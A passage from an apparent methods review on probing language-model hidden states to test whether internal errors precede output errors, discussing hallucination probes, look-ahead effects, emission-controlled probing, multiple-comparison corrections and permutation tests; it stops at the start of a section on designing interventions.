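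At a cutoff of 0.5, the probe missed 81% of the larger model's PITs, 80% of its capability gaps and 47% of its near misses. Base rates probably explain part of these high miss rates. About 83% of attempts succeeded, so a well-calibrated probe needs strong evidence to put the chance of success below one half. But base rates do not explain why the miss rates differ between types of failure. A second probe, trained differently but using the same hidden states, reversed the order of PITs and near misses, so the hidden states alone do not determine which type looks more like a success.

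Another classifier met the margin, but only on the larger model. It used the activations of sparse components of the network to separate capability gaps from PITs after a failed attempt. It beat the strongest of 12 baselines by 0.055 on the larger model and 0.049 on the smaller one.

The main baseline for locating the failing step was a length rule. For an attempt with $L$ steps, it predicts step $f(L-1)$, rounded to a whole number, with $f$ fitted on other problems. If $f$ is 0.75 and an attempt has 21 steps, the rule predicts step 15, which counts as correct if the failing step is between 13 and 17. Such a rule can do well because failing steps typically come 70% to 75% of the way through an attempt.

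| Probe | Model | Probe within two steps | Length rule within two steps | Runs in which the probe won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on failing steps | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
| Trained on failing steps, separate labels | 4B | 42.9% | 44.6% | 0 of 5 |
| Trained on success rates | 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |

The ten runs in the first row cover two training settings, and the probe score is for the better one. No single probe beat the length rule. An average of five probes beat it by 2.6 percentage points under one setting (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0) and by 1.7 points under the other, where the interval included zero.

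The study also checked whether the probe's estimate of success dropped at the failing step. On the larger model, the estimate was 0.035 lower there than at the attempt's other steps, but only 0.005 lower than at other steps in a similar position. On the smaller model, the difference disappeared. Position therefore explains most of the drop, which could have been mistaken for evidence that the probe detected the failure.

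The results do not show that hidden states lack the information. In about half of the attempts, an indexing problem placed the position read for the final step within an earlier step. The labels are also noisy. Of the 815 PITs that appeared in both sets of labels, 84 had a different type in the second set. Subhnil and colleagues think this noise is the more important limitation. They tested only one family of models, on mathematics.

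### A failing step that depends on the future

Subhnil and colleagues also argue that the text up to a step may not determine whether that step is the failing one. For example, a sign error at step 6 might leave an 8% chance that the model will correct it and solve the problem. If the model never corrects the error, the failing step is 6. If it corrects the error at step 9, success becomes likely again, but if it then makes a fatal mistake at step 12, the failing step is 12. The text and hidden states up to step 6 are identical in both cases.

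In general, if $s_t$ is the text up to step $t$, a function of $s_t$ can equal $V_t^*$ exactly only when

$$\mathrm{Var}(V_t^* \mid s_t) = 0,$$

which means that every way the attempt could continue gives the same value. Where the variance is positive, no probe can recover the exact value from the text so far, however well researchers train it, because hidden states are a function of that text. A probe can still estimate the average.

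The argument does not explain the probes' results. Subhnil and colleagues did not measure the variance, and the probe trained on failing steps read the whole attempt, including everything after the failing step. But the argument matters for choosing an output onset. The first step at which $V_t$ itself falls to 10% depends only on the text so far, so it would suit a lead-lag test better. However, it would also count temporary falls, such as the one at step 2 in the earlier example.

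### Signals before the first token

Some probes predict errors before the model has written anything. Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) built FactCheckmate, which uses the model's hidden states as it processes a question to predict whether the answer will contain a hallucination. It was right more than 70% of the time on data with equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers. If a probe has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 30%, and one answer in ten is wrong, only 21% of its warnings are right.

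*HALP* (Kogilathota, G and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 10,000 questions about images. Probes on the final layer at the last token of the question predicted hallucinations with an average AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.694 for probes on the image features alone. Hallucination rates ranged from 6% to 47% across subject areas, so recognizing the kind of question would help a probe. That cannot fully explain the result, because AUROC was still about 0.86 within several areas. But the main comparison does not include a classifier that reads only the question, so it is unclear how much the hidden states add to what the wording already predicts.

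These signals come before the answer begins, so they can predict an error in it but not detect one. The model may already have misread the question or image, but a probe trained only on whether the answer was wrong cannot distinguish a misreading from a hard question. The hidden states up to that point are also the same for every answer the model might sample, so if it answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the probe gives the same output before the right answers and the wrong ones. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) therefore samples several answers and trains its probe to estimate the risk of hallucination, not the outcome of a single answer. If the distance between signal and error is measured from the start of the answer, it equals the error's position in the answer, so a longer introduction would increase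 it.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, asked where in an answer errors are easiest to detect. They fitted probes just before the answer (position 0) and at the next four positions, in seven models answering 500 trivia questions. Detection was best before the answer in some of the larger models:

| Model | AUROC at position 0 | AUROC at position 4 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
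| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.038 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.989 |

The three smallest models showed no significant difference. Roy and colleagues state that the result for Pythia-1.4B survives a Holm correction for seven tests, but that would require a p-value below 0.0071, and none of the results has one. Even a real peak before the answer would be better explained as a forecast of difficulty than as detection of an error that develops as the model writes.

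The output probabilities were also better detectors than the probes in every model with at least 410 million parameters. For Pythia-6.9B, the model's average confidence over the answer had an AUROC of 0.761, against 0.660 for the best probe. (The abstract gives a gap of 0.157, but these figures give 0.101.) Roy and colleagues argue that probes still have an advantage because confidence over an answer is available only once the model has started writing. However, the same computation produces both the hidden state at position 0 and the probabilities for the first token, so the entropy of those probabilities would be a fair baseline for a probe at that position.

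## Whether an early probe reading is a settled state or the next words

Just before a model writes a word, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write it, so a probe for the contents of box C may read "key" from token 72 only because that is the next object the model will name. The probe would then show the error three tokens before it appears in the output at token 75, even if the model had no lasting record of what is in box C. If the model did have a lasting record, the probe would still read "key" when the upcoming words were about something else.

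### How far ahead one hidden state reaches

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Future Lens*, that one hidden state can be used to predict several coming tokens. They copied a hidden state from GPT-J-6B, an open model, into a run on an unrelated prompt that they had optimized to reveal what the state contained about later words. For example, the state after "Madison Square Garden is located in" should yield "York" as well as "New". At the best layers, this method predicted a later token correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from word-pair frequencies. Middle layers worked best for later tokens, while the last layer worked best for the next one.

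This overstates what the hidden state alone contains, because the run also received the tokens in between, such as "New" when it predicted "York". At one of the best layers for the optimized prompt, linear predictors that used only the hidden state were right about 25% of the time. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average.

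In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict each of the next eight tokens of a model's reasoning from one hidden state. For a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the test tasks, the networks' top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy was lower for later tokens, except in formulaic tasks such as counting digits.

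*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) considers two explanations for this look-ahead. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, features that help predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones. The paper finds that breadcrumbs better explain look-ahead on natural text, especially in smaller models, and that pre-caching matters more as models grow. A stored record of box C would be pre-caching, while an early trace of the word "key" would be a breadcrumb.

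In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) tested the two explanations in Gemma 2 2B. They removed one internal feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features that mainly affected the next token contributed more to predictions of up to five tokens ahead than features that mainly affected later tokens. A probe that predicts nearby words is therefore probably using what the model computed for the next word rather than information the model stored for later.

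Some models prepare for a particular later word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that some Qwen3 models represented a word such as "accountant" in advance and wrote "an" instead of "a" because of it. This planning ability grew with size across models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. If the planned word were wrong, that error would come before the output error and could cause it, but it would be an error in the plan for the text, not in a record of what the text describes.

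### Answers readable early in the reasoning

In a long chain of reasoning, a probe can predict the final answer hundreds of tokens before the model writes it, which is too early for this short look-ahead to explain. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of the reasoning in the large open models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The first was a probe that combined the hidden states of all tokens so far, using learned weights. The second was forced answering, which cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once. This is a side-branch measure like the one in the study of when a model commits to a verdict. The third was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the reasoning so far and reported which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

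On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started much lower and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently each method's accuracy rose compared with the monitor's. A value near zero means that the internal answer and the written reasoning developed together:

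| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On easy questions, the internal answer comes well before the written one, but forced answers come early too, so the internal answer is ahead of the written reasoning but not of what the model would say if asked. The monitor is also a weak baseline for what can be predicted from the text, because its instructions discouraged it from solving the question itself. A reader allowed to solve easy questions could probably predict many of the answers from the questions alone.

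Many of these early answers were settled. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. Stopping the reasoning once the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the model's performance and used 68% fewer tokens. But high confidence could be temporary. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that fitted Python 2, and both the probe's reading and the text changed at step 38, when the model identified the difference between the versions.

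Boppana and colleagues also tested whether sudden changes in the probe's reading came before the model reconsidered in writing. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after such a change as in other stretches. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS-120B the written reconsiderations seemed to come first. The results changed substantially with the window and threshold used, so they don't show that either generally comes first.

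Linear probes on single hidden states performed near chance in this study, so a lead-lag analysis that read one position at a time would have missed these early answers.

When a task takes several steps, a probe can't read the final answer until much later. Xu and colleagues had models count how often a digit occurs in a sequence and say whether the total is even or odd. In the model trained on the task, their probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 just before the model counted the last digit and 0.97 just after. The model's running count may have been correct all along, since a later digit can still change the result. To find an internal error in such a task, researchers would have to probe the running count instead of the final answer.

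### Decisions to call a tool or to speak

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a probe could predict whether a model would call a tool, such as a weather service, before the model had written any reasoning. They fitted linear probes to the hidden state just before the first reasoning token in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of tasks. AUROC at that point exceeded 0.90 for both models on both sets. It dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 at the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

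The tool call is too far away for the early probe reading to reflect only the model's next words, but the request and the list of tools may already make much of the decision predictable. The study reports no text-only baseline. One of its task sets mixed simple requests with requests that none of the listed tools could meet, so a probe could do well there by detecting whether a suitable tool was available.

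Esakkiraja and colleagues also changed the signal to see whether the decision would change. They computed the vector difference between the average pre-reasoning states in cases with and without a tool call, then added or subtracted it as the model ran. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and whether the vector was added or subtracted. A vector from an unrelated true/false task reversed none. In one case, Qwen3-4B had correctly declined to play a song because its only tool set the volume. With the vector added, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. The vector was present throughout the reasoning, so the experiment shows that it affects the decision, but not that the decision was settled before the reasoning began.

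*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found that a probe could predict a model's decision well only at the end of its reasoning. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and reasoned about whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at three points up to 75% of the way through the reasoning and was 0.976 at the end.

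That jump is hard to interpret because by then the model has written its explanation and is about to write its decision. The probe may be reading either one, and the text baseline did not include the reasoning. Mendi and Bent warn that probes at this position may recover the written explanation. They also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning, and a probe could read its decision at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. But the decision was the next thing that model would write, so the probe did not detect it any tokens ahead.

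### Two targets at one position

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) developed a control for this problem, called emission-controlled probing, in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. A model that reasons through several candidate answers often names some that it later rejects. Just before it names one of these, the candidate it is about to name differs from its final answer, so a researcher can test which of the two a probe reads from the hidden state.

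Han and colleagues' main task was DecisionDepth, an artificial reasoning task in which every candidate has the same role in the question. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, solved 98.7% of 1,040 problems, and they analyzed only the correct responses. In each response, they found the first wrong candidate the model named before naming the right one, and took the hidden state one token before that candidate. They then fitted two small probes of the same kind, one to predict the next candidate, $M$, and one to predict the final answer, $F$.

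The two targets have different chance levels. With $K$ candidates, random guessing finds the final answer $1/K$ of the time. The next candidate is never the right answer at these positions, so a probe that had only learned to rule out the right answer would find it $1/(K-1)$ of the time. The emission gap subtracts the appropriate chance level, averaged over problems, from each accuracy:

$$\Delta = \Big[\mathrm{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K-1}\Big] - \Big[\mathrm{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K}\Big].$$

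The probes found the next candidate far more often than the final answer:

| Model and task | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logic puzzles | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 0.511 |

The logic puzzles are weaker evidence. They had too few suitable positions, so the analysis includes some from after the model had named the answer. On DecisionDepth, Qwen3.5-4B showed the same pattern at every layer tested from 20 to 32, so the pattern is not specific to the layer that feeds the output.

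The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, the probe identified it 18.2% of the time, about chance. Accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before the mention and 85.7% one token before. Applying an onset rule to these readings would give a lead of a few tokens. But two tokens after the mention, accuracy had fallen back to 38.9%, whereas a settled answer should have stayed readable.

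A probe can also miss the final answer because it is not sensitive enough. To check this, Han and colleagues added the right candidate's vector to each hidden state and refitted the probe. The probe found the answer 97.5% of the time with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at 10% strength and 24.9% at 3% strength. With unaltered states it found the answer 22.1% of the time, so any natural signal of this form was very weak. The model could still have represented the answer in some other form.

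An exploratory test replaced the model's internal state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The next name the model wrote changed to the other candidate's in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%. This fits the interpretation that the state mostly encoded the next word.

### The opposite result in a thinking model

Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode on MMLU questions and found that probes predicted the final answer better than the next option letter. This time the probe combined hidden states from the whole text so far, as in *Reasoning Theater*. The analysis covered every position in the reasoning where the next option letter came within 64 tokens and differed from the model's final answer. At layer 22, over 467 questions, the probes beat always guessing the most common letter by 23 percentage points for the next letter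 and by 63 for the final answer. The difference was almost the same at layer 31.

The probe was doing more than copying letters from the text. Before the model had referred to any option by letter, the final-answer probe already beat the baseline by 40 points. A rule that repeated the last letter mentioned beat the baseline by only 17.5 points.

The analysis also included 102 questions that the model got wrong. On these, at positions where the model was about to name a different option, the probe gave the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the right answer 11.5% of the time. This is an early sign of an output error that the next word cannot explain. But the probe was trained to predict the model's own answer, so its reading does not show that the model had stored a fact incorrectly. The study also did not force the model to answer at the same positions, and those answers might have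 been wrong just as early.

The two gains are not directly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next letter keeps changing. A single guess per question, even if chosen with hindsight, would match the next letter only 57.7% of the time.

Nobody yet knows why the results differ, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed between the two experiments. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but the next-candidate probes did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. An exploratory run of Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU also favored the final answer, by 36 points at layer 19, so the model is probably not the main reason. The kind of question may matter more, since MMLU mostly tests recall and DecisionDepth requires several steps. Boppana and colleagues also found early answers on recall questions.

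### Applying the control to errors

In a lead-lag study, one probe should read the tracked state and another, at the same positions, the wrong word that the model will write next. If $\hat v_t$ is the state probe's reading, $v_t$ the true value and $n_t$ the next object that the model names, an internal error counts toward a lead only when

$$\hat v_t \neq v_t \quad\text{and}\quad \hat v_t \neq n_t.$$

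Suppose the inventory in the box story lists the pen at token 68 and the coin at token 72, and the model then writes "key" at token 76. From token 72 to token 75, the next object is "key", so a reading of "key" for box C does not count. The reading does count at token 71, where the next object is "coin". If the probe has read "key" since token 40, and the story names no other key in between, the 35-token lead still counts. If the probe reads "key" only from token 72, there is no lead. Because $n_t$ comes from later text, this control can be used to test which error came first, but not to warn of errors while the model is writing.

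The chance levels differ here as well. With seven objects, a random guess matches the contents of box C one time in seven. The wrong word is never the true content, so a probe that has only learned to exclude the true content picks the wrong word one time in six. The state probe also needs training examples in which the state and the next object differ, or it may learn to read the next object instead. If a probe finds no early error, researchers can plant a signal to test whether it would have detected one.

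*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a reason to control for more than the word the model writes. Six models tracked the value of a variable through Python programs. When a model predicted the wrong value, a probe found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as chance. But the right value ranked second in the model's output in 29% to 41% of cases, and the probe did not beat the model's output scores in any of the six models. Researchers using the box story should therefore also check, on a side branch, how highly the output already ranks "key" for box C.

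Keeping only positions where the state and the next word differ may also make the probe less accurate. Rofin and colleagues found that probes on an Othello model were more accurate for squares that affect which moves are legal next than for squares that don't, and that the gap widened in deeper layers. They attribute this to training, which directly rewards the model only for what helps with the next move. Probes can still read the irrelevant squares because later moves depend on them and because the model uses the same weights at every position. Similarly, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that models applied to new tasks tend to treat different boards alike if the boards allow the same next moves. Some apparent internal errors will therefore reflect distinctions that the model never represented well. Comparing the probe's error rate with its rate on similar squares in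 error-free games would show how many.

A reading can also pass the control because it has little to do with the output. Balogh and Jelasity found that the changes to a hidden state that would most affect their chess board probe were almost at right angles to those that would most affect the next move. The probe was therefore not just predicting that move. But they also take the result as evidence that the board reading and the next move are only weakly causally linked, which is consistent with the finding that a misread board could explain only a small share of illegal moves.

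The control may leave nothing to test in models that work out a box's contents only when asked. When Tang and colleagues probed CodeLlama-13B at the token that names a box, the probes found only 36% of the objects in the box, and only 9% of the objects they listed were there. The marks such a model stores at each operation can still be tested. In "Remove the hat from Box 0", the words after "hat" are not about box 3, so a wrong mark at "hat" cannot preview the later answer.

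## Searching over layers, lags and thresholds

To test whether internal errors come before output errors, a researcher has to choose a layer to probe, a lag to test and a threshold for each error series. Trying every combination produces many false positives. In a model with 32 layers, testing 20 lags at each layer takes 640 tests, and about 32 of them will be significant at the 5% level even if no layer contains an early signal. With five thresholds for each series, there are 25 pairs of thresholds and 16,000 tests, of which about 800 will be significant by chance.

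The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive. For $m$ independent tests at level $\alpha$, it is $1-(1-\alpha)^m$ (Nalborczyk and Bürkner, 2025, *Precise temporal localisation of M/EEG effects with Bayesian generalised additive multilevel models*). At $\alpha = 0.05$, that is 40% for 10 tests and practically 100% for 640. Tests on neighboring layers and lags are not independent, because they use nearly the same data. The expected number of false positives among 640 tests is still 32, but they tend to occur together, so one search may produce none and another may produce a hundred side by side. A block of significant results across neighboring layers and lags can therefore arise from a single chance fluctuation in the data.

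### The best layer looks better than it is

Suppose the true average lead is zero at each of 32 layers, and each layer's estimate has a standard error of 2 tokens. Each estimate is unbiased, and a test at a layer chosen in advance would be sound. But if the estimates are independent, the largest of them averages 4.1 tokens. If the true lead were 5 tokens at every layer, the largest estimate would average about 9. Correlation between layers reduces this bias, but at a correlation of 0.75 it is still about 2 tokens.

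Neuroscientists have had the same problem. Discover's *"Voodoo Correlations" in fMRI* describes Vul's argument that many published correlations between brain activity and personality were too high. Researchers had picked the brain locations with the strongest correlations and then reported those same correlations.

### Resampling prompts instead of tokens

*Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, a guide for interpretability researchers, points out that significance tests usually assume independent observations. Tokens from the same text are not independent. If the probe misreads box C throughout 10 of 50 stories, each 200 tokens long, and never in the other 40, the error rate is 20%. Resampling the 10,000 tokens gives a 95% interval of 19.2% to 20.8%. But another 50 stories could easily include 6 or 14 that the probe misreads, and resampling whole stories gives an interval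 of about 9% to 31%, which is 14 times as wide.

Most data are less extreme. If two tokens from the same story have a correlation of $\rho$ and each story has $n$ tokens, the variance of the average is $1+(n-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the tokens were independent. With a $\rho$ of 0.1 and 200 tokens per story, the correct interval is still 4.6 times as wide as the one from resampling tokens.

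A bootstrap by prompt works as follows:

1. Draw as many prompts as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement, and keep each text whole.
2. If there are several continuations per prompt, draw continuations with replacement within each chosen prompt.
3. Find both onsets again in this sample and recompute the average lead.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of the leads.

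If the researcher picked the best layer, step 3 has to pick it again each time, or the interval won't include the uncertainty in that choice. Even then, the selected lead is biased upward. An interval for the lead itself is also better than a comparison of separate intervals for the two onsets. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain revealed by magnetoencephalography* computes this kind of interval for the time between two peaks in a brain response.

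### Permutations that keep each series intact

The re-pairing test described earlier keeps each series' autocorrelation, but it needs enough texts. With $n$ texts there are $n!$ arrangements, so three texts cannot give a p-value below 1/6 (about 0.17). *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* warns that 10 recordings allow at most 100 pairings of a response with a stimulus, so 1,000 random pairings will include many repeats.

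For a single long text, Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, proposes sliding one series along the other without wrapping its end around. The researcher cuts $N$ positions from each end of the first series and measures its association $V_0$ with the matching part of the second. The next step is to repeat the measurement with the second series shifted by every $s$ from $-N$ to $N$, and count

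$$m = \sum_{s=-N}^{N}\mathbf{1}[V_s \ge V_0].$$

The test rejects independence if $m \le \alpha(N+1)$. With $N=19$ and a 5% level, the unshifted value has to exceed all 38 shifted ones. Harris simulated 1,000 pairs of unrelated series that changed slowly between two states. A standard test that ignored the autocorrelation usually found a relation, but the shift test found one in only 10 of the 1,000 pairs. It detected the relation in 869 of 1,000 related pairs. Testing a 20-token lead would require a $V$ that compares each output score with the probe's score 20 tokens earlier.

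Like circular shifts, the shift test assumes constant statistical properties, but in only one of the two series. *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans* presents a method, closely parallel to lead-lag analysis, that tests whether states decoded from brain activity follow one another at a fixed delay. The brain replays sequences in bursts, which violates the assumption, so circularly shifting the decoded states produced false positives. Probe errors may also come in bursts, for example after an object moves, so re-pairing is safer when there are enough texts. With only a few long texts, researchers can shift each one by its own random amount and pool the results, as *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* does with recording sessions.

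### Correcting for the whole grid

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For 640 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.000078, which would take at least 12,799 permutations to reach. This is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. The maximum-statistic correction takes the overlap into account:

1. Compute the test statistic for every layer and lag, on a common scale.
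2. Re-pair the texts at random, with the same pairing for all layers and lags, and recompute all 640 statistics.
3. Record only the largest.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold for the real grid.

Only 5% of re-paired grids contain any result above the threshold, because a grid contains one only if its largest result is above it. The threshold would be about 3.8 standard errors if the 640 tests were independent and 1.6 if they were all identical. The permutations give the right value in between. TDLM applies this correction to its search over delays. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) is a primer on such tests for brain images.

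Re-pairing cannot show which series comes first, so a test of direction needs a different randomization. For each text, researchers can measure the correlation with the probe $k$ tokens ahead and subtract the correlation with the output $k$ tokens ahead. They can then randomly flip the sign of each text's whole grid of differences and record the largest average, as in step 3. *Dynamics of scene representations* flips the signs of whole recordings in this way. The test assumes that the differences would be symmetric around zero if neither series led. This assumption holds in the earlier Granger example, where a cleaner probe falsely appeared to lead.

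Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Rousselet sets out, the researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{\alpha k}{m}.$$

The $k$ smallest p-values then count as significant. This method suits a survey of which layers carry a signal, but not a claim about the longest lag. Suppose 100 of the 640 tests detect real effects with tiny p-values. The next smallest p-value then only has to be below 0.0079, a hundred times the Bonferroni limit, so a few false positives are likely among the remaining tests, and one of them may be at the longest lag. The same method dated 32% of onsets too early in Rousselet's simulations.

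### Why a cluster does not date an onset

Cluster-based permutation looks for runs of neighboring positions that differ between two conditions. It can detect a weak effect that lasts for many positions. Maris and Oostenveld (2007), in *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data*, describe the standard version for brain recordings. A lead-lag study could use it to compare internal scores before output errors with scores at matched positions in error-free texts:

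1. Compute a t-value for the difference at each position.
2. Keep the positions where it exceeds a threshold, and join neighboring ones into clusters.
3. Add up the t-values in each cluster and record the largest total.
4. Shuffle the labels "error" and "no error" among whole texts and repeat steps 1 to 3, at least 1,000 times.
5. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a larger total than the real data.

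Maris and Oostenveld's example comes from a listener who heard sentences with either sensible endings or absurd ones, such as climbers reaching the top of a tulip. The 151 sensors and 600 time points gave 90,600 comparisons, and none was significant after a Bonferroni correction. The cluster test found two significant clusters, which together ran from 244 to 1,630 milliseconds after the start of the last word.

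The test rejects only the hypothesis that the conditions are the same everywhere, and its p-value applies to the cluster as a whole, so the result doesn't establish that the effect began at 244 milliseconds. Noise next to a real effect can join the cluster and move its edge. In the simulations in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance of effect* (Sassenhagen and Draschkow, 2019), the cluster began before the true onset in more than 20% of runs. In Rousselet's simulations, it began too early in only 0.3% of runs but was typically 34 milliseconds late.

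A cluster's estimated edge also depends on the amount of data. The FieldTrip toolbox's *How NOT to interpret results from a cluster-based permutation test* notes that more trials make an effect detectable earlier, even though it does not start earlier. Similarly, if a probe is less noisy than the output score, its cluster will tend to start earlier even when both errors begin at the same token. If the probe's signal is significant 10 tokens before the error and the output's is not, that does not establish a lead either, because it does not test the difference between them.

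Nalborczyk and Bürkner instead fit a smooth curve to the whole series and use it to date the onset. In their simulations with 20 participants, the average error was 2.8 milliseconds, compared with 7.6 for the cluster method and 102 for Benjamini-Hochberg. But the simulated signal was smooth. If a probe's reading of box C flips at a single token, a smooth curve would spread the jump over earlier tokens, as a centered average does.

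### Choosing on one set of prompts and testing on another

The maximum-statistic correction gives a valid p-value after a search, but the estimated lead at the best layer is still too large. Splitting the prompts into three sets corrects both the p-value and the estimate. The first set is for training the probes, the second for choosing the layer, lag and thresholds, and the third for testing that choice once. All continuations of a prompt must be in the same set. In the example with no true lead, choosing the best layer on half of the prompts would give an average lead of 5.9 tokens on that half, since halving the data raises the standard error to 2.8. The same layer would have an average lead of zero on the other half.

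The protection lasts for only one test. If a researcher sees a null result, tries another layer and tests again on the same prompts, the test set has become part of the search. Harris similarly warns that data used to help choose the measure of association should not be used to assess its significance.

It helps to write down the decision rules before looking at the test set. These include the onset rule, the false-alarm rate, the direction of the effect, the texts to exclude and the smallest lead that would count. Subhnil and colleagues set one such rule for their probes, a margin of 0.05 in AUROC.

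### A warning one turn earlier

Litchiowong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, tested for early warnings that a conversation between people would break down. The data were 652 discussions on Wikipedia talk pages, 389 of which ended in a personal attack. In the theory, a conversation can reach a tipping point, and its fluctuations should grow beforehand. The main measure was how much two speakers differed in their emotional use of the same words, which Litchiowong could compute for 500 of the conversations. The test compared conversations that broke down with those that stayed civil, using the trend in this measure's variance over five turns.

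Litchiowong then moved the five turns back to see whether the signal appeared earlier, and did the same for conciliatory replies and toxicity. These are the p-values:

| Measure | No turns left out | Last turn left out | Last 2 left out | Last 3 left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional difference | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.336 | 0.789 |
| Conciliatory replies | 0.016 | 0.309 | 0.997 | 0.070 |
| Toxicity | 0.444 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

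On its own, the p-value of 0.028 would suggest a warning one turn before the final window. But it is the sixth smallest of 12 p-values, so it narrowly misses the Benjamini-Hochberg limit of $0.05 \times 6/12 = 0.025$. The limit is the same if only the four tests of emotional difference are counted, because 0.028 is the second smallest of those. Litchiowong reports the adjusted value of 0.056 and calls the difference in timing exploratory. The only early signals that remain significant after correction over all 12 tests are for toxicity, which was meant as a baseline.

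The search also included the length of the window used to compute the variance. With no turns left out, the p-value for emotional difference was 0.484 with three turns, 0.054 with four, 0.001 with five, 0.003 with six and 0.734 with seven. Only 65 conversations were long enough for the seven-turn test. Litchiowong chose five turns to match earlier work but had not registered the choice in advance. Multiplying 0.001 by five to correct for the five lengths gives 0.005, so the result for the final turns remains significant.

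The direction of the effect was also open to interpretation. The theory predicts rising variance, but the variance fell in both groups, and fell faster in the conversations that broke down. Litchiowong suggests that it had peaked earlier and was already collapsing. On a second dataset of 1,169 Reddit conversations, the same measure gave a p-value of 0.267. These threads were shorter and their labels noisier, but Litchiowong accepts that the Wikipedia result may not generalize.

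Even a smaller p-value would not have established an early warning. Litchiowong estimated each speaker's emotional use of a word from the whole conversation, so the value one turn before the final window already contained information from later turns.

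## Changing the internal state to test whether the earlier signal matters

An internal error can come before the output error every time and still have no effect on it. Hidden states contain information that the model never uses, and a probe can read that information as easily as any other. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained a network on a version of Othello in which discs never change color. Every game then fills the same checkerboard, so a disc's color follows from its square. A linear probe read the board perfectly, even from an untrained network. But when the researchers changed the hidden state to recolor one disc, the predicted moves barely changed.

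Regressions and hazard models use only observational data, so they cannot rule out that the internal signal predicts output errors without helping to cause them. An intervention changes the internal state but keeps the preceding text the same. Difficulty, length and wording therefore match between the runs with and without the change, so any difference in output must come from the change.

### Designing the edit

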